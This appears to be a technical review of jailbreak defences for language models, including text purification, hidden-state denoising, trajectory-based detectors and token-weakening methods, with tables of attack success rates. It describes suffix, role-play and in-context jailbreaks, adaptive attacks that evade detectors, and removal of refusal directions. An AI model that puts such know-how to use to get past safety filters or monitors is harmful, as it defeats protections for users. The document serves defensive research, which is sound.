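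DiffTextPure does not distinguish the request from a suffix, so it corrupts tokens in both at the same rate, β. The probability that a request or suffix of n tokens is left unchanged is therefore (1 − β)ⁿ.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrupted tokens in a 20-token suffix | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that the whole suffix escapes | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.000001 |
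| Chance that a ten-token request escapes | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

At β = 0.1, about one suffix in eight would reach the restoration step intact. At β = 0.25, the setting in the attack experiments, about one in 300 would. Shorter suffixes are more likely to stay intact. At β = 0.25, the five-token suffix in the toy prompt would do so 24% of the time.

The drawback of the higher setting is that 94% of ten-token requests also lose at least one token. If β were 1, none of the original wording would remain, and the restorer could not distinguish between prompts of the same length.

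### The ideal restorer

Some target models might be able to answer the corrupted prompt directly, as they do in SmoothLLM. Chen and colleagues add a restoration step because many models, especially small ones, handle corrupted text badly. Some commercial services also don't let the defender change the system prompt, so there may be no way to tell the model that its input contains random errors.

Call the corrupted prompt z and a candidate for the clean text x₀. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x₀ was the original:

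p(x₀ | z) = p(z | x₀) · p(x₀) / p(z)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking:

p(x₀ | z) ∝ p(z | x₀) · p(x₀)

The factor p(x₀) is how likely the candidate x₀ is as text, which a language model can estimate. The factor p(z | x₀) is the probability that corrupting x₀ would produce z. The defender knows this exactly because they chose the corruption process. An ideal restorer samples x₀ with probability proportional to the product of the two factors.

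With masks, p(z | x₀) takes only two values for a given z. It is zero if the candidate x₀ disagrees with any visible token, because masking never changes one word into another. Otherwise it is βᵐ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where m of the n tokens are masks, whatever words fill the gaps. The ideal restorer therefore keeps the visible words and fills the gaps according to what people usually write.

In the toy question, the restorer would almost certainly put "juice" back between "grapefruit" and "while", because the surrounding words make it likely. A gibberish token isn't predictable from the words around it. If its log-probability is −11, as in the toy suffix, the restorer has about one chance in 60,000 of putting it back. If several such tokens were missing, it would practically never restore them all.

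Random replacement is harder to undo, because the restorer also has to work out which tokens are wrong. Suppose a candidate differs from z in k places and the vocabulary has V tokens. Then

p(z | x₀) = (1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · (β / (V − 1))ᵏ

After taking logarithms and dropping the terms that are the same for every candidate, the quantity that ranks the candidates is

log p(x₀) − λk, where λ = log[ (1 − β)(V − 1) / β ]

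This is the likelihood-minus-distance objective from the previous section, with the number of replaced tokens as the distance. But the distance is measured from the corrupted prompt, and an ideal restorer samples from the candidates instead of always taking the best one. The value of β now determines the penalty λ. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Chen and colleagues used, λ is about 13.0 at β = 0.1 and 11.9 at β = 0.25. More corruption lowers the penalty for each edit, as it should, since more of the tokens in z are probably wrong.

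### What happens to the suffix and the request

The formula also shows that an ideal restorer may leave a gibberish suffix unchanged. Replacing a gibberish token at −11 with an ordinary one at −2 raises the log-probability by 9, which is less than the penalty of 11.9. Randomly corrupting a quarter of the tokens would rarely produce an unbroken run of gibberish, so the text was more likely strange to begin with. The restorer should rewrite the suffix only if its tokens are at around −14 or below.

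Both kernels also keep the number of tokens fixed. The restorer can change a suffix, but it cannot delete it.

Chen and colleagues describe two favourable outcomes and give an example of each. In one, the restored prompt keeps the harmful request word for word, but the gibberish suffix after it has changed in several places. Stray symbols have replaced a recognisable word that may have encouraged the model to write something like an encyclopedia article. The model refuses the request, so the suffix has lost its effect even though it is still there.

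In such cases, the attack probably fails mainly because of the random damage. In the SmoothLLM experiments, random changes alone were enough to disable early suffixes. Restoration is still useful because it repairs the request, which the target model has to understand to refuse or answer it.

In the other example, the restorer changes the request itself. A user asks for step-by-step instructions for hacking into a corporate network, and the restorer rewrites this as a question about how to log into one. The target model then answers the harmless question. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the restorer's training text, which contains few harmful requests, so the restorer is more likely to produce a harmless wording. Unlike the first outcome, this one doesn't depend on the target model refusing.

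This works less well for honest users. A security trainee who asks how intruders hack into a network would get advice about logging in. A refusal would at least be obvious, but the system gives no sign that it changed the question, so the trainee may conclude that the chatbot is bad at following instructions.

The same substitution can occur in questions unrelated to crime. At β = 0.25, the software masks "nitisinone" in a quarter of attempts. If the word's log-probability given the rest of the sentence is still −9, the restorer recovers it only about once in 8,100 times. The target model would nearly always receive a question about a more common drug, and the user might follow advice about the wrong drug. Random replacement adds a smaller risk, because an ideal restorer would mistake the name for an error and replace it about 5% of the time even when it hasn't been corrupted. *MANATEE* denoises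 the model's hidden states instead of editing the words.

The 2025 version of the paper argues that benign prompts are already likely text, so purification changes them very little. This seems right for a question made of common words, but is much less convincing for names, numbers, code or any request that depends on its least predictable word. A later version withdraws the claim that purification always raises likelihood, and notes that a real language model does not necessarily sample from the ideal distribution.

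### Choosing a restorer

For most experiments, Chen and colleagues used a discrete diffusion model, which learns to restore text corrupted to many different degrees. At each position, the model estimates how much more probable the text would be with a different token there, and it uses these estimates to undo the corruption in steps. Such a model can write from scratch by starting with only masks or random tokens, but DiffTextPure starts it partway through the process, at the level of corruption just applied to the prompt.

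A chatbot can also restore the text if it is given suitable instructions. The team asked it to fill each mask with exactly one word, keep every visible word, and return the text unchanged if it contained no masks. They also had to tell it to ignore whether the request was harmful, because GPT-4o sometimes refused to restore sensitive text without that instruction.

Small models failed at the task. Vicuna often repeated its instructions, Llama 2 echoed parts of them, and Llama 3 sometimes returned only a note that there was no output. These are older models with seven or eight billion parameters, so a small model might still be able to learn the task. Chen and colleagues suggest fine-tuning small models for it.

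GPT-4o restored masked prompts well, but this did not always make harmful requests innocent. It could sometimes infer a harmful request from context even when the words that had made it harmful were gone. With random tokens, it tended to change too many words, often making harmful ones benign. The result therefore depends partly on the restorer. One with extensive knowledge of harmful requests may put the harm back, while one that edits freely may remove it along with other things the user meant.

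### Results against attacks

The main experiment used 50 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection and three target models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The attacker prepared each prompt against the undefended model and didn't know about the defence. The defence used a β of 0.25 and the diffusion model as the restorer.

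Four of the attacks, GCG and its relatives MAC, I-GCG and I²-GCG, search for suffixes. AutoDAN evolves more readable jailbreaks. ICA is a fluent attack that precedes the request with sample conversations in which an assistant complies with other harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues compared DiffTextPure with a perplexity filter and three defences that add text to the prompt. ICD adds examples of refusals, Self-reminder adds a reminder to behave responsibly, and PAT adds a safety prompt optimised against attacks. The attack success rates on Vicuna were as follows:

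| Defence | GCG | MAC | I-GCG | I²-GCG | AutoDAN | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 34% |
| Perplexity filter | 28% | 76% | 4% | 2% | 48% | 34% |
| ICD | 30% | 4% | 12% | 4% | 4% | 18% |
| Self-reminder | 40% | 6% | 74% | 14% | 8% | 50% |
| PAT | 6% | 8% | 18% | 14% | 2% | 18% |
| DiffTextPure, random tokens | 2% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 84% |
| DiffTextPure, masks | 2% | 14% | 8% | 14% | 6% | 70% |

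Averaged over the four suffix attacks, the attack success rate against DiffTextPure is 7% with random tokens and 9.5% with masks, compared with 11.5% for PAT and 12.5% for ICD. Each attack was tested on only 50 requests, so a single request changes that attack's success rate by two percentage points, and the lead over PAT and ICD is slight. DiffTextPure has a clearer advantage over the perplexity filter, and its results also varied much less across the suffix attacks.

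DiffTextPure cut AutoDAN's success rate from 96% to 6%, which is a little surprising because purification isn't supposed to do much about readable text. This is possibly because AutoDAN also optimises its wording against a particular model, which may leave it sensitive to random changes. But defences that only add text to the prompt did about as well, so AutoDAN may just have been easy to stop.

By contrast, ICA succeeded more often with the defence. On Vicuna, its success rate rose from 34% without a defence to 84% with random tokens and 70% with masks. On Llama 3, it rose from 14% to 27% and 31%, respectively. Chen and colleagues think that purification, which was supposed to help the target model recognise harmful requests, may reword such prompts so that the request is less obvious.

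Part of the increase could be an artefact of the scoring. The judge searched each answer for a fixed list of refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. Useful advice on logging into a network therefore counts as a failure of the defence, and so does a confused reply to a garbled prompt. The rule could also miss successful attacks, because a response can contain a refusal phrase and then go on to help. Measuring how much of ICA's gain is real would require a judge that checks the answers for harmful content.

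On the two Llama models, DiffTextPure held the success rate of all four suffix attacks to 4% or less. These results do little to distinguish it from defences that only add a few sentences to the prompt. ICD also stayed within 4% apart from one 6% result, and Self-reminder stopped every attack on Llama 2.

The differences were much larger when the attacker knew the defence. Chen and colleagues ran I²-GCG against each complete defended system. The attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests against the other four defences. Against DiffTextPure it succeeded on 12% to 20%, depending on the model and the kernel. Some of this gap comes from DiffTextPure's randomness. The same suffix can score differently on each try, which makes it hard for the search to find improvements, so a better attack might succeed considerably more often. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the measured robustness as a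 loose upper bound, and they derive separate certificates for safety detectors placed behind the purifier.

### Running cost and utility

DiffTextPure corrupts and restores each prompt once, whereas SmoothLLM runs the target model on several copies. DiffTextPure also requires no retraining of the target model and no access to its internals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the computational overhead negligible in their workshop paper, *DiffTextPure*, but give no timings. Negligible overhead is plausible when a small diffusion model restores prompts for a large chatbot, but less so when GPT-4o restores them, because a chatbot has to write the whole prompt out again. With a 500-token prompt, the user would wait for another 500 tokens before the answer could begin.

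There is less evidence about utility. Chen and colleagues report no scores for the quality of a chatbot's answers after purification. Their check on ordinary prompts covers only the safety detector. They made 100,000 corrupted copies of each of a set of questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and calibrated the detector so that it flagged none of them as harmful. This is reassuring about false alarms, though a later version of the paper notes that the team used the same questions to set the detector's threshold. The check doesn't show whether the restored questions keep their original meaning, because a question that now names the wrong drug would still be harmless.

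Arithmetic problems are an obvious weak point. If a problem contains four numbers and each is one token, all four stay uncorrupted only 32% of the time at β = 0.25. The surrounding text can indicate that a number belongs in the gap, but 17 usually fits as well as 71. A wrongly restored number matters less if the purified text goes only to a safety detector, as in the setup Chen and colleagues used for their certificates.

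With a detector, the defender could purify a copy of the prompt, check the copy, and send the user's original wording to the target model if the copy passes. The numbers and the drug name would then reach the model unchanged. But so would the suffix whenever the detector missed the harmful request, and the detector would miss one if the restorer had changed "hack into" to "log into".

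## MANATEE: moving internal representations toward those of benign prompts

DiffTextPure has to output specific words, so it can turn a question about a rare drug into one about a common drug. *MANATEE*, a defence from 2026, modifies the numbers that the target model computes from the prompt without changing the prompt's words. It learns the pattern of these numbers for benign prompts. When a new prompt produces unusual numbers, it moves them toward that pattern.

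### Hidden states and the score function

A language model starts with one vector per token, called an embedding. Each layer then adds an update to every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. The vectors passed between layers are called hidden states. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The last token's vector is especially important because it can draw on the whole prompt and the model uses it to predict the first word of the answer.

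A hidden state h is therefore a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Ordinary prompts crowd into some regions of this space and leave nearly all of it empty. The density p(h) measures how crowded each place is, and the score function is the gradient of its logarithm:

s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

At each point, the score is an arrow pointing in the direction in which log-density rises fastest. For a single bell-shaped cloud with centre μ and variance v in every direction, the score at a point h is (μ − h)/v, so the arrow points at the centre and gets longer with distance. With several clouds, the arrows bend toward whichever has the most influence nearby, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) illustrates. Small steps along the arrows move a point toward regions where data is more common.

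The score is easier to learn than the density itself. A density has to add up to one over the whole space, and the constant that ensures this is infeasible to compute in 4,096 dimensions. But the constant is the same everywhere, so it vanishes from the score, which is the gradient of the log density. To learn the score, a program adds noise of a known size σ to real hidden states and trains a network to predict the noise. If ε̂ is the best prediction, in units of σ, the score of the noisy data is −ε̂/σ. TARO uses the same link between denoising and likelihood for images. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes the standard version, which trains the network at many noise levels. The high levels help because an attacked state may be far from any training example, where a network trained only on slight noise would be unreliable.

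The main problem with gradient ascent on token embeddings is that it has to end at real tokens and often returns to the ones it started from. Working on hidden states avoids this because the next layer accepts any vector. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that this makes hidden states well suited to diffusion. However, a vector that the next layer accepts may still lead to nonsensical output. In one of their examples, pushing the hidden states toward the topic of scientific testing made the model keep repeating a single phrase.

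Following the arrows all the way uphill would also be a mistake, because every prompt would end at a nearby peak and lose what distinguished it from other prompts. Langevin sampling, which *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) combines with a learned score, avoids this by drawing from the whole distribution. But a purifier has to return a benign state that still represents the user's question, so diffusion purifiers usually add a moderate amount of noise to the original state and then remove it.

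The amount of noise matters a great deal. Suppose that, along one direction, questions about common drugs average 0 and questions about rare drugs average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that common drugs make up 99% of these questions in the training data. A question about nitisinone, a rare drug, starts at 4, and the added noise happens to leave it there. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, an ideal denoiser would give the state an 86% chance of belonging to the rare group. That chance falls to 36% at a standard deviation of 1 and 5% at 2. Real hidden states can differ along thousands of directions, so the two groups may be much easier to tell apart, but enough noise to hide an attack could still hide which drug the question is about.

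### A denoiser inside a text classifier

In *DiffuseDef*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on classifiers. Their denoiser sits between the encoder, which turns a text into hidden states, and the final layer, which turns those states into a label. They froze the encoder and trained the denoiser, a single extra layer, to predict the noise added to the hidden states of clean texts. For each new text, the system makes ten noisy copies of the hidden states, denoises them in five steps and classifies their average.

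On AG News, the denoiser raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 54.7% to 84.5%, while accuracy on clean texts fell only from 95.0% to 94.8%. The classifier had already been adversarially trained, so this gain was on top of an existing defence. Accuracy under attack was 64.2% without the averaging and 57.1% without the denoising. Because the added layer is small, the system needed 267 billion operations per text, compared with 459 billion for methods that run the whole classifier ten times. A classifier with no defence needed 46 billion.

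Denoising moved the attacked states only part of the way back to those of the clean text. The average distance between the two fell from 12.53 to 10.66, or about 15%. That was close enough to recover most labels, but a chatbot would probably need a much closer match.

### How MANATEE works and what it achieved

*MANATEE* applies the method to chatbots. It learns the score function only from benign hidden states, so it needs no harmful examples. When a prompt produces an anomalous state, a diffusion process projects that state toward the benign region, and the target model continues from the altered state. The defence leaves the model's architecture unchanged and avoids the computation of repeated fine-tuning.

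The argument for using only benign data is that a classifier trained on known attacks may miss one that looks different, while even an unfamiliar attack should differ from benign prompts. An unfamiliar but legitimate request may also differ from them, so the results depend heavily on what the benign data includes. For example, "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" is harmless but would look unusual compared with a collection of recipes and travel questions.

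The system that Luo and colleagues built gives a concrete picture of the projection, although they designed it to keep text fluent while they steered a model toward a topic or personality. They trained a diffusion model on one billion hidden states from web text, all from the middle layer of a Llama model. To correct a state h, they mix it with random noise,

z = (1 − t) · h + t · noise

with t = 0.5, and then remove the noise in 20 steps. A larger t corrects more and preserves less. They also suggest that a high denoising error could flag unusual states, which is one way a defence could decide when to act.

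When Luo and colleagues used this process to alter every token of ordinary text, the instruction-tuned Llama's average loss rose by 0.086, which corresponds to a perplexity about 9% higher. That increase is fairly small, but an average over all tokens can stay low even when a few names or numbers are seriously damaged. This is also a good reason to alter only the states that look anomalous.

The abstract of *MANATEE* reports tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, all released in 2023 or 2024. It says the defence cut the attack success rate by up to 100% on certain datasets while preserving utility on benign inputs. The 100% figure is the best result, so the typical reduction could be much smaller. Even a 100% reduction would not show whether the model refused, answered a different question or wrote nonsense, since none of these counts as a successful attack.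 The utility claim is plausible for ordinary prompts, whose states need little correction, but tests on rare names, code and alarming-sounding questions would make it more convincing. The abstract does not mention tests against attackers who know about the defence.

### Jailbreaks can already be close to benign prompts

MANATEE assumes that a state closer to benign data is safer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against this in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. At each layer of the model, their detector, MTK, ranks 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts by their distance from the tested prompt's last-token state. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign references. This average can range from 5.5, when the ten closest references are all benign, to 805.5, when every harmful reference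 is closer than any benign one. A simple anomaly detector, trained only on benign prompts, then examines the averages from all the layers.

Benign prompts stayed near benign references across the layers, while jailbreaks moved back and forth between benign and harmful ones. In the researchers' example, the jailbreaks were close to harmful references around layers 16 to 20, then drifted toward benign ones after about layer 22. If MANATEE worked on a late layer, a jailbreak's representation might already be near benign ones, leaving little to correct. A middle layer would leave more to correct, but Zhang and colleagues found that the most informative layers vary with the model and even with the prompt.

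Their attacks on other detectors are further evidence that a state can be inside a learned safe region and still lead to a harmful answer. One detector learns a safe region at a single layer and flags any prompt outside it. When the attacker optimised prompts to stay inside that region, the detector caught none of them, and the prompts still drew harmful answers on 62% of requests to Llama 2 and 92% to Vicuna.

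MTK held up better, catching 76% and 85% of the strongest attacks designed against it on the same two models. In another test, more encouraging for MANATEE, the attacker pulled each jailbreak on Llama 2 toward its nearest benign reference at every layer. The attack obtained harmful answers on 75% of requests with a weak pull, 30% with a slightly stronger one, and close to 0% with the strongest. It may therefore be hard for a jailbreak to stay close to a real benign prompt at every layer and still obtain a harmful answer. But the search was balancing these two aims, and it may have stopped optimising for harmful answers when closeness carried more weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might manage both.

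Other studies disagree about where jailbreaks lie among a model's internal representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks look harmless at layer 5 and harmful by layer 15, which may be an earlier part of the path that Zhang and colleagues describe. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that, in a model that reads both images and text, jailbreaks formed a region separate from both benign inputs and inputs that the model refused. That is close to what MANATEE needs, because the jailbreaks would stand out from benign data. By contrast, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven attack families on Llama-3.1-8B and found that they occupied different regions and partly overlapped with benign prompts. Some of that overlap may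 be an artefact of compressing thousands of dimensions into three for the plots.

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier analysis that had used 100 prompts of each type. At that size, most jailbreaks appeared on the benign side of a straight boundary. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts, the boundary was no longer straight, and half of the jailbreaks were grouped with the harmful prompts. Results from a few dozen prompts are therefore weak evidence for or against MANATEE.

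### Would the model refuse, or answer something else?

Even if the projection makes a jailbreak look like a benign prompt, it is not obvious that the model would then refuse it. Models refuse prompts that they recognise as harmful, and MANATEE's benign data contains no such prompts. A text purifier might recover the plain harmful request, which the model could then refuse, but there is no particular reason to expect a score learned only from benign states to move the jailbreak's representation toward that of the plain request.

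In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, and found one direction that tracks whether the model recognises harm and another that tracks whether it is about to refuse. Plain harmful prompts are high on both and benign prompts on neither. Earlier work showed that removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests. A purifier that moves a harmful prompt toward benign ones may therefore remove the signals that would have led to a refusal.

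The effect would depend on the attack. In tests by Chua and colleagues, role-play prompts suppressed refusal but left the harm signal intact, reworded requests suppressed the harm signal but activated refusal, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. The code requests were already close to benign prompts on these two measures, so a purifier might barely change them. Moving the role-play prompts toward benign states could remove the remaining harm signal, which a defender would want to keep.

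What happens next depends on how much of the request survives:

| What the projection removes | Likely response |
|---|---|
| The attack's effect, leaving the harmful request recognisable | A refusal |
| The harmful content | An answer to a different, harmless question |
| The harm and refusal signals, leaving the content | A harmful answer |
| Too much of everything | A vague or nonsensical answer |

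The second outcome is safe but misleading, as in DiffTextPure's example about logging into a network. A projection may also give mixed results if it changes only some tokens or one layer, because later layers can still use information about the original request from the other tokens' vectors.

Luo and colleagues' steering experiments show that the third outcome is at least possible. They pushed an instruction-tuned model toward an "evil" personality, then used their diffusion model to make the hidden states more natural. At the same level of fluency, the personality came through more strongly than before, so the correction made the states more typical without making the answers safer. MANATEE's narrower training data should help avoid this, because Luo and colleagues' diffusion model had learned from general web text, which includes much cruelty.

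A useful check would give the defended model harmful requests with no jailbreak. These are also unlike benign data, so the defence might alter them. If the defence lowered the refusal rate, the projection would be weakening the target model's safety training.

### Defences that restore the refusal

Gao and colleagues instead try to keep states inside the region where the model recognises harm and triggers its safety checks. From more than 30,000 prompts, they concluded that jailbreaks push states outside this region. When they moved the states of plainly harmful prompts in random directions, the defence success rate started above 99% and dropped sharply once the shift passed a certain distance. To keep states inside the region, their defence compresses unusually large or small values toward the layer's average. They report an average defence success rate of over 98% and a loss of less than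 2% on general abilities. If they are right about the mechanism, moving a harmful prompt's state toward those of benign prompts takes it in the wrong direction.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, also try to bring the refusal back, but with a separate search for each prompt. They observe that attackers usually need many attempts to find a working jailbreak, and infer that a small disturbance should often make it fail. Their program changes one number in a token's embedding, usually the last token's, and runs the model to see whether it refuses. It first tries moving the embedding toward a few "anchor" tokens that worked well on other prompts, then tries random changes. If any attempt within a fixed limit produces a refusal, the system blocks the prompt. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

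The detection rates cover jailbreaks that had worked on the undefended model, and the false-alarm rates come from two sets of ordinary instructions:

| | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PAIR (reworded requests) | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Random search (suffixes) | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| I-FSJ (example conversations) | 100% | 100% | 99% |
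| AutoDAN-Turbo (learned strategies) | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| False alarms on AlpacaEval | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms on IFEval | 0% | 2% | 0% |

These results are strong for fluent attacks such as PAIR, which a perplexity filter did nothing to stop. AutoDAN-Turbo was much harder to detect. When Lin and colleagues let it adapt to the defended system, it succeeded on 17% to 33% of requests, compared with 31% to 75% without a defence. The low false-alarm rates are less informative than they look, because the model is very unlikely to refuse ordinary instructions. A small change to the internal representation of a nurse's question about lethal doses might be enough to make the model refuse it.

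This approach never changes the question the model answers, so it can't swap one drug for another. However, it needs a lot of computation. The search stops early when it finds a refusal, but a benign prompt normally uses the whole search budget, and detection reached about 90% only after about 50 attempts.

Lin and colleagues also tried adding noise to hidden states in the deeper layers. The noise had to be much larger and seldom produced a refusal, and refusals became rarer with depth. MANATEE moves states in a learned direction, so it might succeed where random noise fails. But it probably can't rely on jailbreaks being as fragile deep inside the model as they are at the input.

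## Token Highlighter, RID and IBProtector: finding and removing the tokens that cause compliance

A purifier that scores likelihood can miss a role-play jailbreak written in plain English, and it may remove a rare drug name that the user needs. Token Highlighter instead weakens the tokens that contribute most to the target model's compliance. Real Intentions Defense (RID) and IBProtector are designed to keep the tokens that carry the request and drop the rest.

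Likelihood and influence on compliance pick out mostly the same tokens in an optimised suffix. The attacker's search chose those tokens because they make compliance more likely, and nothing in a basic search favours readable text. The two criteria disagree about most other parts of a prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Unlikely as text? | Drives compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix | Yes | Yes |
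| Readable role-play around a harmful request | No | Yes |
| Rare drug name, code or web address | Yes | Usually not |
| Ordinary words in a question | No | Some do, such as "how" and "please" |

### Weakening the tokens behind "Sure"

Successful jailbreaks often get the model to open its answer with agreement. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, use that opening to measure how ready the model is to comply. They take a fixed sentence y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and compute

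affirmation loss = −log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the prompt's n tokens. A low loss means that the model is likely to agree. If a jailbreak raises the probability of the sentence from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the loss falls from about 20.7 to 6.9.

The next step is to find how sensitive this probability is to each token. The software computes a gradient for each embedding, and the length of that gradient is the token's influence:

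influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

With embeddings of only three numbers, a gradient of (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) would give an influence of √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3. The defence selects the fraction α of tokens with the most influence and multiplies their embeddings by β, a number between 0 and 1:

xᵢ′ = β · xᵢ for the selected tokens, and xᵢ′ = xᵢ for the others

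At β = 0.3, an embedding of (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (0.6, −0.3, 0.15). Its direction doesn't change, so the model receives a weaker version of the same word. Hu, Chen and Ho call this soft removal. They prefer it to deletion, which earlier work had found to harm answers to ordinary questions.

Suppose the drug question from the toy example has a suffix of six gibberish tokens, making sixteen tokens in all. With α = 0.25, the defence selects four. If the suffix tokens have influences of 1.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and no word in the question exceeds 0.5, all four selected tokens are in the suffix. The other two suffix tokens are unchanged, but an optimised suffix may well stop working when most of its tokens are weakened. The defence also leaves "Nitisinone" unchanged if its influence is, say, 0.1, however unlikely the word is as text.

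The defence has no threshold, though, so it weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, even a harmless one. If a 500-token request has a 20-token suffix, the defence selects 130 tokens, and at least 110 of them belong to the request. If a 10-token request is inside a 200-token story, it selects about 52 tokens and leaves roughly three quarters of the story unchanged.

The length of a gradient also leaves out its direction, so a token can rank high whether it makes agreement much more likely or much less likely. The name of a weapon, for example, could rank high because it pushes the model toward refusing, and weakening that token would then help the attacker.

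In the paper's three worked examples, the selected tokens were mostly the right ones. For GCG, all were in the suffix. For TAP, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request until another gives in, they included the role-play, the storytelling and an instruction to begin with agreement. In harmless questions and plain harmful requests, the method selected tokens such as "How", "What", "Please" and the question mark. This is reassuring evidence that it would leave the drug name alone, but a few examples can't show how often it selects something important.

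The main experiment used 100 AdvBench requests, six attacks and two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, a role-play template and Manyshot, which puts invented conversations before the request. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, scored the answers. The defence reduced the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 73.0% to 14.2%. Gradient Cuff, the best earlier defence, reduced it to 24.3%. Llama 2 was harder to jailbreak, and every defence brought its rate close to zero.

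Hu, Chen and Ho measured utility with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions. Its win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model. Token Highlighter kept the win rate high, but so did a control that shrank randomly chosen tokens. Models evidently tolerate some shrinking almost anywhere in a prompt, at least on instructions like these. The gradient matters for stopping attacks, but utility depends mainly on how many tokens the defence shrinks and by how much.

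The margin for error in β can be small. When the team combined Token Highlighter with the Self-Reminder safety prompt, Vicuna gave these results:

| β | Average attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder alone | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

Between 0.4 and 0.3, the attacks nearly stop working and utility falls moderately. Shrinking the tokens further adds almost no protection and makes the answers much worse. The best value may differ between models, since the main experiment used 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama 2.

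Token Highlighter adds one forward and one backward pass to each prompt, so it is much faster than defences that run the model many times. It requires access to the model's gradients, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. When attackers knew the defence and adapted to it, the success rate on Vicuna rose by only ten percentage points for GCG and four for TAP. These small increases are encouraging, but the defence's own team designed both adapted attacks.

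### Attention slipping

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), a later paper by the same team, offers an explanation of why the method works. When a model processes a token, each attention head gives that token and the ones before it weights that add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. The paper measures the total weight on the harmful request just before the model writes the first word of its answer, divided by the weight the same request receives when it is sent alone.

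On Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search to 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed 60 tokens long, so the extra text alone does not explain the fall. There was a similar fall with AutoDAN and with invented conversations. Replacing parts of the attack text with the letter "x" returned attention to the request and made the attacks succeed less often.

Token Highlighter has the same effect. On GCG prompts, a smaller β raised the weight on the request and lowered the attack success rate. A natural interpretation is that the request and the attack text compete for attention, so shrinking the attack tokens returns some attention to the request, which the model then recognises and refuses. If so, the defence works in nearly the opposite way to a projection toward benign hidden states, because it makes the harmful request easier to recognise.

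The evidence is still mostly correlational. A stronger setting also damages the attack text in other ways, and that damage could cause the refusals even if attention plays no role. SmoothLLM showed the same pattern with random edits.

A defence called Attention Sharpening provides a more direct test. It leaves the prompt unchanged and divides the attention scores for the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1 before turning them into weights. If two tokens have scores one point apart, their weights are normally 73% and 27%, but at T = 0.4 they become 92% and 8%. Across four models, jailbreaks that had all worked before succeeded 51% of the time on average with this defence, while the average win rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7%.

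The fall supports the idea that attention matters, but it doesn't necessarily show that attention returns to the request. As Hu, Chen and Ho point out, sharpening may instead concentrate attention on the attack text. The model may then answer something other than the harmful request, which also counts as a failed attack.

The same experiment retested Token Highlighter on models released in 2023 and 2024. The jailbreaks came from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and invented conversations, and every one had succeeded without a defence:

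| Model | Jailbreaks that still succeeded | Win rate without defence | Win rate with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 76% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 87.1% | 87.4% |

These success rates aren't directly comparable with the much lower 14.2% on Vicuna, because this test excluded attacks that had already failed, used a different judge, and set β to 0.5. The researchers chose that value to bring Token Highlighter's success rates close to those of Attention Sharpening. A smaller β would probably have stopped more attacks and harmed more answers. At this setting, which caused almost no loss of utility, about half of the working jailbreaks got through on average.

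### Extracting the request

RID tries to recover the question behind an attack rather than weaken the attack. In *Unraveling the Mystery*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the target model the user's text and ask it to extract the unbiased part, including the actual question but not the user's opinions. The model is then given the extracted question, without the original prompt, and told to answer it safely.

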